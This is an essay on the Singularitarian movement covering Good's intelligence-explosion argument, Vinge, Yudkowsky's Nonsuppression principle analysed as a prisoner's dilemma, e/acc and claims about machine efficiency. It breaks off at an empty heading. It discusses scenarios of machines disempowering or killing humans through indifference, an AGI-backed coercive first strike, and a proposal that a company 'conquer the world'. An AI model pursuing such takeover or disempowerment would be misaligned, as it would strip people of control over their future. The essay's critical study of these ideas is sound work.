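# The Singularitarian movement and its case for a peaceful technological singularity

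## What the singularity is and who the Singularitarians are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which people create greater-than-human intelligence and change becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. Singularitarians think this event is desirable and act to bring it about. The movement grew out of a circle of Californian futurists in the 1990s and took definite shape in 2000. Its name has since gone out of fashion, but many of its ideas remain current. One is that the world can move without violence or coercion to a machine-dominated society, in which machines do most of the thinking and work and hold most of the effective power. The case for this claim is scattered across the work of several writers rather than set out in a founding text. These writers disagree with one another, and some never called themselves Singularitarians.

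### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The central argument is older than the movement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Later writers mostly use "superintelligence" for something slightly weaker, a mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

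Good spent only half a sentence on that condition, but much of the later dispute over a peaceful singularity concerns it. He still wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess that the machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry has held up better.

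Good also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument does not justify that certainty. It shows that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon, and an explosion needs improvements that do not peter out. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) stated the missing condition by comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *k*, one initial improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all. If *k* is 0.9, the sum comes to ten and the process stops. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements, and growth continues until it meets some physical limit. A small difference in *k* can therefore determine whether an explosion occurs, and Good's argument does not establish its value.

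Evidence from human research gives some reason for doubt. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), two political scientists' history of predictions about AI, cites work by Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new idea takes more effort to find. This evidence isn't conclusive, because human researchers take decades to raise and train, while a laboratory can run as many copies of a machine researcher as its computers allow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides Good's single loop into three: AI improves its own software, the technology of chips, and the production of chips. The software loop will probably close first, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. If the software loop is enough for an explosion, people may have little time to respond, but if all three loops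 are necessary, the explosion can't happen until new factories are built.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's argument and popularized the term "singularity". He had first published the idea ten years earlier, in the magazine *Omni*. The term goes back to a remark by John von Neumann, which Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased in 1958, about progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas Vinge meant the creation of superhuman intelligence. Vinge saw four ways this could happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might "wake up". The link between person and computer might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

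Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, which has not yet passed. He also thought nobody could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it lets someone else get there first. This is awkward for anyone who hopes for peace, because the rivalry that makes the singularity unavoidable is also a reason to expect people to fight over it. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results, and admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer than building AI, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure.

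### Three meanings of one word

In the same 2007 essay, Yudkowsky distinguished three theses: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He complained that people were mashing them into "Singularity paste". Each thesis has a modest version and a strong one.

Accelerating change is the thesis that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will underestimate how much will change. The strong version holds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future advances will arrive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of accelerating change, but the idea is much older. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at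 the latest.

The Extropians, the libertarian futurists from whom the Singularitarians came, estimated how long computers would take to match the brain's processing power. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues credited the brain with 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses and firing up to 1,000 times a second, which gives 10¹⁷ bits per second. A 1998 computer chip managed about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits per second, and the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about 100 computers. Together, those computers would fall short of the brain by a factor of roughly 50,000. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the gap closes in about 32 years.

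If the estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the calculated date moves by only about 20 years. But expert estimates varied by more than that. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of up to ten billion. At the same doubling rate, those two estimates give dates about 46 years apart. The calculation also leaves out software and assumes that the doubling continues.

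Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, rejects that last assumption and argues that growth under competition eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. But according to Fisher and Severini, he set the ceiling for internet use too low, expecting it to settle at about 72%, and in the United States it has passed 90%. Neither side can tell from past data which curve is right, because an S-curve looks exponential until it begins to bend.

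Vinge's own thesis, the event horizon, has two versions. The modest one is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before it. The strong one is that nobody can predict such a future at all, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being as intelligent as that mind. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its moves would have to play at its level, but even a poor player can predict, with some confidence, that it will win. If the same holds for a superintelligence, we can learn more about the future from its goals than from its plans.

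Good's intelligence explosion is the third thesis. The three theses support each other in their modest versions but contradict each other in their strong ones. For example, someone who extends today's hardware trends to the year 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting a period that is unpredictable under the event horizon thesis. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after far faster minds take it over, which contradicts the intelligence explosion thesis.

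The prospects for peace vary a good deal with which meaning of "singularity" is intended. If change merely accelerates, laws, markets and habits can still adapt, though with difficulty. In an intelligence explosion, the outcome could depend mostly on the goals of the first machine to pass the threshold. Someone who believes in the strong event horizon has no basis for promising either a peaceful or a violent outcome.

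People use the term no more consistently today. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we are now in the singularity", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. He described an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which is accelerating change, though in 2025 he had used Vinge's language and written that humanity was past the event horizon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spoken in May of the foothills of the singularity, according to Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that none of the executives making such claims had defined the term, and that people can still switch the systems off. His complaint about definitions is fair, because rapid progress is good evidence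 of accelerating change but does not by itself establish that a machine surpasses every human at everything, which was Good's standard.

### From believers to activists

The Extropians were transhumanists who wanted to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. An institute followed in 1990, an email list in 1991 and the first conferences in 1992, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. When The Observer (1995) profiled the Extropians, they had their own T-shirts and handshake, and a custom of taking upbeat new names.

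Extropians also had a political principle, which the answers compiled by Krieger and colleagues describe as live and let live, so long as the other person does not initiate the threat of force. Their recommended reading included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a defence of a stateless society. The Singularitarians thus inherited a hostility to coercion that predated their writing about superintelligence.

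Mark Plus, one of the members with a new name, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity, but did little with the word. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable and who works to that end. Wanting a singularity only for oneself did not count. Yudkowsky also proposed a rough scale, on which helping when the occasion arises counts for 25%, looking for occasions for 50%, and planning and creating them for 80%. He later recalled on the Alignment Forum that he had asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word when he decided to build a movement, and that Mark Plus had agreed. By December 2001 the new usage had caught on well enough for More (2001), revising the Extropians' lexicon, to list "singularitarian" among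 the obvious terms he had yet to add.

The movement gained an organisation in mid-2000, when Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to bring about the singularity about as fast as possible. Within eight months he began to worry that high intelligence would not produce benevolence on its own, and he turned to the problem of Friendly AI, a self-improving AI whose goals stay benevolent towards humans as it grows more capable. The Singularity Institute later described its task as working out how to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good, not predicting whether they would be. It has since become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Yudkowsky has told readers to treat whatever he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person,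 so he no longer stands behind the movement's founding text. Its arguments may still be good, but they can't be taken as his present opinion.

As the founders grew more cautious, people began to use the label more loosely. In a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", Kurzweil applies the word to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. This definition requires a change in outlook but no action. Annual Singularity Summits gave adherents a place to meet, and in 2009 Singularity University opened at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley to prepare leaders for accelerating change. Some people came to use the label for anyone who predicts a singularity, welcome or not. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves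 the Elder Singularitarians.

### Who holds the name, and who only shares the arguments

Few people now call themselves singularitarians. The clearest example is David Wood, a British futurist who puts the word on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, Wood defines singularitarians by their views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least the common sense and general knowledge of a human. They believe that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would transform human existence, and would be very hard to control. They also believe that some of the possible outcomes would be dreadful and others wonderful.

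Wood's list differs considerably from the Principles of 2000, because a person could accept every item on it and still conclude that nobody should bring about the singularity. Wood in effect returns to the 1991 sense of "Singularitarian", which means someone who holds a belief, and adds a warning. He concedes that only a small minority hold even these views.

Altman and Hassabis use the word "singularity" but do not call themselves Singularitarians. Fisher and Severini argue that such people keep the movement's habits of thought, and they trace Altman's confidence in unstoppable exponential progress back to Vinge.

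Hans Moravec and Robin Hanson matter more to the case for a peaceful transition, though neither adopted the Singularitarian label. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the hardware estimates that Vinge relied on. He was also a leading early advocate of uploads, which are human minds copied from brains and run as software. Hanson, an economist, debated the singularity with Vinge and Yudkowsky on the Extropians' email list in September 1998. The exchange is preserved as Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

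The philosopher Nick Bostrom is harder to classify, because others have often counted him as a member. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini reply that the respondents had probably absorbed Singularitarian thinking, and note that about 68% of them came from conferences run by the pollsters. This sampling is a good reason to distrust the dates they predicted, but it is weaker evidence about where they got their opinions, since an engineer can come to expect human-level AI simply by working on it.

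These distinctions matter mainly because it would be unfair to hold Yudkowsky to Hanson's claims about property and trade, or Hanson to Yudkowsky's hopes for a benevolent machine.

### What "peaceful" means

A transition to a machine-dominated society could be peaceful in three respects. It is non-violent if no person or machine kills or attacks anyone. It is non-coercive if nobody uses force or the threat of it to make people act or accept something. It preserves human influence if people keep a real say over their own lives and their common future. Losing that influence is usually called disempowerment.

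Motive is irrelevant to the test of non-violence. The Singularity Institute thought a machine was more likely to endanger people through indifference than hatred, because it may have other uses for the scarce resources they need to live. A machine that starves people this way has still killed them. Coercion has a fairly narrow meaning here. An employer who replaces a clerk with a cheaper machine has not forced the clerk to do anything. If nearly everyone is replaced and people lose their bargaining power along with their wages, the harm counts as a loss of influence.

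A transition can pass one test and fail others, as an example from Transpolitica shows. One military power builds AGI before its rivals and uses it to threaten them with a devastating first strike, and they surrender. Wood compares this to Japan's surrender in 1945, although Japan surrendered after two atomic bombs had been dropped, whereas in this scenario the threat is enough. Nobody dies, so the transition passes the test of non-violence. It fails the test of non-coercion because whole nations have submitted under threat, and the test of influence because their citizens now live on terms that the winner sets.

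Coercion and disempowerment can also occur separately. A state forces people to pay taxes, but citizens who can vote the government out keep their influence. Vinge describes the reverse case in his sketch of the best outcome he could imagine. Some people become superhuman, and those who prefer to stay as they are receive kind treatment, perhaps including "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Nobody has attacked or threatened these people, but they are masters in appearance only. Whether they have any real influence depends on what would happen if they gave an order that conflicted with the machines' goals.

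## The rule against suppressing technology

The Singularitarians inherited the Extropians' hostility to force, and in 2000 Yudkowsky turned it into a rule he called Nonsuppression, under which Singularitarians should not start forcibly suppressing the development of any technology. This was the closest the movement came to a written commitment to peace. But the rule protects people who want to develop technology, and a peaceful singularity would have to protect everyone else as well.

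### The nine principles

Nonsuppression is the last of the nine principles in *The Singularitarian Principles*. In an earlier draft, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle a strict test of membership that would apply even to an AI Singularitarian, but most of them then needed so many qualifications that they were no longer interesting. He kept four as parts of the definition and offered the other five as descriptions of what most Singularitarians think, which someone could reject and still be a member.

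The four definitional principles are Singularity, Activism, Ultratechnology and Globalism. Under Singularity, Yudkowsky observes that how people picture the event shapes their character but should make little difference to what they do. Activism requires Singularitarians to work towards the event. Ultratechnology requires that it come about by natural, technological means. A Singularitarian may privately expect the Singularity to trigger Armageddon, as long as that belief does not influence the engineering.

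Globalism is the principle most directly related to peace. A Singularitarian must want the singularity for humanity as a whole, and must count another group's success as success. Yudkowsky compares the term to "libertarian", which describes someone who advocates liberty for a whole society, for whatever reason. Someone who wants liberty only for himself might just as well favour a dictatorship. A person who hopes to become the first upload and leave everyone else behind wants a singularity but isn't a Singularitarian. Selfish motives are acceptable if the person believes the rewards are open to everybody.

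This requirement obliges Singularitarians only to share humanity's fate, so they can pursue the singularity without humanity's permission. Yudkowsky accepts as a Singularitarian even someone who thinks the singularity will exterminate humanity, as long as that person expects to die too.

The five descriptive principles are looser. Apotheosis is the hope that every human being can keep growing without limit. Solidarity holds that humanity's best chance of survival is to reach the singularity as fast as possible. Intelligence is respect for intelligence, human or greater, as the best guide for a species that may be too young to know what it should ultimately value. Independence makes the singularity a personal goal, which a Singularitarian would keep pursuing even without leaders or other Singularitarians. Nonsuppression is meant to stop these independent people from sabotaging one another's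 work.

The text mixes Yudkowsky's opinions from two periods, so it shouldn't all be read as what he believed on any one day. He published it on 1 January 2000, and that October he conceded in an email, *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0* (2000), that it needed revision. He revised it on 19 April 2001, the day after *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), his announcement of a long paper on how to make AI benevolent. The passage on Apotheosis reflects his turn to Friendly AI, but under Solidarity he still wants the singularity as fast as possible.

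### Four reasons for the rule

Yudkowsky first suggested the idea in an email, *Principle of Nonsuppression* (1999). A correspondent had suggested that governments might postpone disaster by banning assemblers, the molecule-building machines that nanotechnology enthusiasts hoped to create. A rival group, the Transtopians, wanted to monitor AI research and curb it if necessary. Yudkowsky, who feared nanotechnology and wanted AI, wrote that if the Transtopians succeeded in regulating AI, he might have no choice but to push for regulation of nanotechnology.

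The Principles use this threat of retaliation to argue for a truce. For anyone who loves technology A and hates technology B, there is probably someone who loves B and hates A. If the two camps sabotage each other, less far-sighted organisations will end up in charge of both technologies. Yudkowsky describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked.

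He gives no payoffs, but ranking the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) is enough to show the structure. A camp scores 4 if it suppresses its rival's technology while its own goes ahead, 3 if neither camp suppresses the other's, 2 if each suppresses the other's, and 1 if only its own is suppressed. The AI camp's score comes first in each cell.

| | Nanotechnology camp holds back | Nanotechnology camp suppresses |
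|---|---|---|
| **AI camp holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **AI camp suppresses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the nanotechnology camp holds back, the AI camp scores 4 by suppressing and only 3 by holding back. If the nanotechnology camp suppresses, the AI camp scores 2 by suppressing and 1 by holding back. The same reasoning applies to the nanotechnology camp, so both suppress and score 2 each, although each would score 3 if both held back.

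Nonsuppression might work even though camps are still tempted to break it, because it is conditional and lets a camp act against anyone who deliberately moves against it. Suppose the camps meet repeatedly, the scores measure how much each outcome is worth, and a single attack ends the truce for good. A camp that keeps the truce gets 3 in every round, while a camp that breaks it gets 4 once and 2 in each later round. If δ is the chance of a further round, keeping the truce is at least as good as breaking it when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ ½. But a camp may have no chance to retaliate once its rival has built a superintelligence, so the truce is weakest when the stakes are highest.

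A deeper problem is that Yudkowsky uses "hate" to mean believing that a technology will destroy the world, and people who believe that aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the nanotechnology camp thinks AI has a probability *p* of killing everyone, and values extinction at 0. If both camps hold back, AI goes ahead, so mutual restraint is now worth only 3(1 − *p*) to the nanotechnology camp, while mutual suppression is still worth 2. Once *p* exceeds one third, the camp prefers mutual suppression and has no reason to accept a truce. Zero is also a high value for human extinction. If the camp values it at −97 instead, the threshold falls to one in a hundred.

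The Transtopians' founder, den Otter (1999), raised much the same difficulty at the time. In *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, he wrote that mutual sabotage would probably get everyone killed, but so would letting Yudkowsky do his "AI thing". If mutual suppression carries its own probability *q* of killing everyone, as he conceded, it is worth only 2(1 − *q*). With *p* at 50% and *q* at 40%, restraint wins by 1.5 to 1.2, but with *q* at 10% it loses by 1.5 to 1.8. The two men needed to settle whether an AI project was more dangerous than a fight over one, which they couldn't do by appealing to the prisoner's dilemma.

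Yudkowsky also argued that bans put dangerous work into worse hands. He wrote that if the Western democracies ban nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists will develop it instead, and that an outlawed AI project will have to work in secret, where outsiders can't catch its mistakes. He also wrote that refusing to develop nuclear weapons could have let Hitler, or later Stalin, win. In his first reply, den Otter disagreed about nuclear weapons, saying that without the effort to suppress their proliferation, "we probably wouldn't be here right now".

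Nuclear weapons may be a poor guide to whether other technologies can be suppressed. In the same discussion, Bradbury (1999) pointed out that uranium mining and rocketry are large, expensive and fairly easy to observe, while biotechnology and nanotechnology can work at very small scales. The strength of Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on how small a dangerous project can be. Training the most capable AI systems now takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but the computing needed to reach a given level of ability tends to fall over time.

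He next warned that anyone who persuaded Congress to regulate nanotechnology would draw its attention to AI, brain modification and everything else that Singularitarians wanted. He compared this to dropping a match in a fireworks factory, and predicted that a push for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would produce a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill". This may be shrewd politics, but it can only persuade enthusiasts, because someone who thinks several of these technologies are dangerous will be pleased if fear of one leads lawmakers to examine the rest.

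Finally, Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows enough to choose for others. He held that the end doesn't justify the means, because in human life the means so often fail to achieve the end. Stopping nanotechnology, for example, might also stop the hardware that AI will need. He compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out the tyres. I don't think this was special pleading, since he opposed banning nanotechnology even though he believed it would inevitably lead to a short, planetwide war. But ignorance of the consequences is an equally good reason not to build a technology.

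### What the rule still allows

Yudkowsky likened nonsuppression to the anarcho-capitalist ban on initiating force and said that non-initiation of suppression would be a more accurate name, since the rule forbids only initiating it. He defined suppression as coercing competitors or trying to crush them instead of converting them, so persuasion is always allowed. Den Otter's main proposal, to talk individual scientists out of dangerous research, did not break the rule, though he hinted at "more drastic measures" for those who wouldn't listen.

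The rule also applies only to the development of a technology, not to its spread. Yudkowsky fully supported stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that once the company Zyvex had nanotechnology, he would want Zyvex to conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could get the technology.

When a critic complained about "control freaks", Yudkowsky explained why he thought the libertarian solution would fail. People can resist ordinary violence by keeping the means to fight and joining forces against anyone who starts using force, but the first person to use force with nanotechnology might wipe out everyone else. He argued that whoever gets nanotechnology first therefore has a responsibility to prevent its spread "by any means necessary". He added that he would much rather have AI, which would make global surveillance unnecessary, and that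 the first developers of nanotechnology probably wouldn't be powerful enough to prevent its spread. Den Otter thought the idea was terrible. He replied that an American attempt to conquer the world in 1945 would most likely have ended in nuclear war, and that unchecked power would have turned the United States into a dictatorship.

The Principles do not include the proposal for conquest, but they do include the distinction behind it, between developing a technology and proliferating it. That distinction is hard to maintain. If a second company invented nanotechnology independently, it would see its work as development, while the first company would see it as proliferation. A rule that protects only development can end up protecting only whoever develops a technology first.

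### From the Extropians to a policy on AI

Yudkowsky traced the rule to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", though he admitted that an intellectual heritage isn't an argument. The closest written precedent is the principle of Open Society in *The Extropian Principles* (More 1998), which More summed up as preferring "exchange over compulsion". He held that no group of experts can understand a whole economy and society well enough to control them, and that many voluntary experiments will therefore work better than one central plan. Yudkowsky's argument from ignorance applies the same reasoning to technology.

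The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described the Extropians as people who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments. More's own text is milder, supporting the rule of law and favouring "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". It also sets two conditions that Nonsuppression lacks. People may try any idea "with the consent of those involved", and a strict community is acceptable only if its members are free to leave.

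By June 2001 the rule had grown into a policy on AI. In its policy chapter, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave regulation and relinquishment a minus and "selective support" a plus.

He opposed regulation partly because he expected the most advanced projects to have the best researchers. A review board could therefore help only if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and even then it would impose its ideas on all the better projects too. He also doubted that a law could ensure the qualities that matter. A legislature can order programmers to write modular code, but programmers who don't understand the concept will write code that only looks modular. An inspector could check an AI for certain design features, but not whether its programmers had deceived themselves about its goals.

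Relinquishment means that nobody ever develops the technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in 2000 that "we" must relinquish several dangerous technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that humanity lacks the unity this "we" implies. He suggested trying relinquishment first with nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Meanwhile, computers would keep improving, putting AI within reach of noncompliant states, then smaller factions, and eventually a lone hacker in a basement. He argued that more computing power makes AI easier to build but not easier to make benevolent, so delay would let less capable people build it without making their task any safer.

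Selective support means choosing which technology you want to come first and trying to accelerate it. It can do some good before anyone wins political power, and it requires no coercion. But it only works if careful projects can win the race. Yudkowsky thought they could, because he expected making an AI friendly to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the project, so a careless rival would save little time by skipping it.

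Yudkowsky admitted that this might change if computing power became so plentiful that developers could evolve an AI instead of designing it. A project that cheated would then finish first, and humanity might survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred". Today's developers train their systems with vast amounts of computing power and design little of the result by hand, which is close to the case he feared. He has since changed sides. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction* (Shapira, 2026) lists a recent post of his titled "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction".

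### People who never agreed to the risk

More's condition about consent leads to the main objection to Nonsuppression. If someone builds a superintelligence, "those involved" are everyone alive, and none of them is free to leave. A group that builds one with a real chance of killing people imposes that risk on billions who never agreed to it. On this view, the builders are the aggressors, and a government that stops them is acting in defence, which Nonsuppression permits.

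Strictly speaking, the builders haven't coerced anyone, since they have neither used nor threatened force. But people needn't wait for an explosion before they stop a neighbour from storing dynamite in their shared cellar. Similarly, people living next to the fireworks factory in Yudkowsky's analogy might reasonably worry about the factory itself, not only the match that worried him.

A defender of the rule can answer that all activity imposes some risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never consented, and if every risk counted as aggression, almost nothing would be permissible. This is true, but it means the size of the risk matters. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that most forms of unfriendly AI would threaten intelligent life on Earth with extinction.

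His better answer was that holding back imposes risks too. He warned that people who find all such risks equally unacceptable may choose badly. They may prefer a policy with a 5% chance of avoiding danger altogether and a 95% chance of running a 90% risk, for a total risk of 85.5%, over one with a 20% risk. If building Friendly AI is the 20% option, then a ban puts bystanders in greater danger, and they haven't consented to that either.

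The arithmetic is right, but the percentages are only an illustration, and the conclusion depends on the real ones. The answer also fits badly with Yudkowsky's argument from ignorance. If nobody knows enough to decide which technologies to stop, it is hard to see how anybody knows enough to accept a 20% risk on everyone's behalf. Globalism doesn't help either, because sharing a danger with people, as a drunk driver does with his passengers, is different from having their consent.

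A ban may still be unwise, since it might fail or, as Yudkowsky feared, drive the work underground. But defenders of Nonsuppression can't claim it is the only option that forces nothing on anyone.

### Effective accelerationism

A bolder version of the rule appeared in 2022 with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of its founding texts, by the pseudonymous Jezos and bayeslord (2022), starts from a physics theory described in Jezos's newsletter, that life emerged because matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. This is a weak basis for a policy, since how life began doesn't determine what people should do next.

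In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a conversation transcribed on diyhpl.us, Jezos recalled that the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) had bonded over their opposition to AI safety and to people who "seek to control our lives". The journalist Kevin Roose reported in *The Automation Race* that e/acc wanted no guardrails or gatekeepers, and he saw a resemblance to the Extropians. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a self-described radical libertarian likewise writes that e/acc is really about everything people used to discuss on the Extropian mailing lists.

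E/acc differs from Nonsuppression in two large ways, however. Yudkowsky proposed a truce among people who each feared somebody's technology, whereas e/acc's supporters, according to Roose, don't fear powerful AI. They therefore have little use for the argument from the prisoner's dilemma. They also favour spreading AI software through open release, so that big corporations don't control it, but Yudkowsky's rule allowed people to stop dangerous technologies from spreading.

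By 2026, people with far more power than e/acc's pseudonymous founders were attacking advocates of AI safety. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that groups tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk, belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* links accounts that mock such "doomers" to a political fund affiliated with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had added "e/acc" to his social media profile in 2023. But people can oppose regulation without accepting e/acc's philosophy, and some opponents have an obvious commercial interest.

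E/acc hasn't got its way on policy either. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for evaluating the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. By October, the commentator thezvi, in *AI #189*, saw the attacks on safety groups mainly as an attempt to halt a growing shift in opinion. Voluntary evaluation isn't suppression by Yudkowsky's definition, because it coerces nobody. A draft bill, also from June 2026, goes further by requiring leading developers to hire outside auditors. The draft gave the auditors no power to enforce their recommendations, but a congressional aide told Transformer that the final bill would make companies do whatever the auditors thought necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected review boards with that kind of power to do more harm than good.

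## The claim that machines think and work more efficiently

Efficiency is an important part of the case for a peaceful singularity. If machines think and work much better than people, employers, customers and voters will hand over one task after another because they prefer the results, and nobody will need force to bring about a machine-dominated society. Advocates credit machines with advantages in speed, copying, memory, coordination, self-editing and energy, and some argue that these will produce runaway progress. Several of these advantages are already visible, but runaway progress is much less certain because research includes steps that faster thinking doesn't shorten.

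### Speed

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) contrasted gigahertz processors with the brain's "200-hertz neurons", which fire about 200 times a second. A two-gigahertz processor completes two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. If thought sped up by the same ratio, a machine would do eight hours of thinking in about three milliseconds.

But a clock cycle and a firing neuron do very different amounts of work. A simple processor performs roughly one operation per cycle, while the brain's neurons all work at once. On the Extropians' figures, the brain has 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, and a 2 GHz processor cycles ten million times faster than a neuron. If the processor needs one cycle to update each connection, it takes 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, to imitate what the brain does in 1/200 of a second. It would therefore think ten million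 times more slowly than the brain.

AI chips perform thousands of operations per cycle, and good software may not need to imitate every synapse, so machine thought can still be fast. Measured times give a better idea of how fast. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests AI agents (language models that use tools and work through a task alone) on physics research from start to finish. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, averaged 1.7 hours per run, which is quick for research but far longer than milliseconds. One run in twenty took more than five hours.

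Speed doesn't make a mind more intelligent, either. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, borrows an example from Vinge: a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, similarly wrote that a chimpanzee can't do in 100 years what a human does in 95. Customers can already buy speed separately from intelligence. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*.

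In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) works out what a mind would gain from running faster. If a mind and everything around it speed up equally, it notices no difference. If only the mind speeds up, it has longer to reflect on each observation, so its decisions should improve. But by its own sense of time it also waits longer for new information, and at some point more thinking about the same facts stops helping.

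### Copying, memory and coordination

A clearer advantage of software minds is that they can be copied. Hutter notes that duplicating one should be as cheap as duplicating any other file, unless copy protection or copyright law prevents it. The owner would pay only for the memory to store the copy and the computing power to run it.

Anthropic gave two demonstrations when it released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. More than 1,000 agents spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing code, and produced a working prototype of an operating system. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that another 1,000 took 30 hours to turn the existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports that an earlier attempt with an unreleased Claude model took 11 days,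 nearly nine times as long.

A long proof or a large program can be split among many workers, and a proof checker or a software test can accept or reject each piece separately. Many other tasks are harder to divide. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that nine women can't produce a baby in one month, and that 10,000 researchers can't do in one year what 100 do in a century. Hutter also saw no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result. Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy is a poor check on the first.

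*I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, a short Edge essay in praise of machine-run companies, predicts that computers will become wiser than people because they share knowledge more easily and keep it for longer. There is now good evidence for part of this. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished calculations from across theoretical physics, and doubted that any physicist had the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra got 98% right with web access and 92% without it. Many of the problems rely on published formulas, so the small drop suggests that the model had memorised much of the literature.

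In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) doubts that more knowledge will lead to superintelligence. He observes that humanity as a whole already has the contents of the Library of Congress, and that they have "only taken us so far". This argument is a little hasty, because humanity's knowledge is spread among millions of specialists who often can't read one another's papers. A machine that holds all of it might connect results that no person has ever seen together.

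### Self-editing

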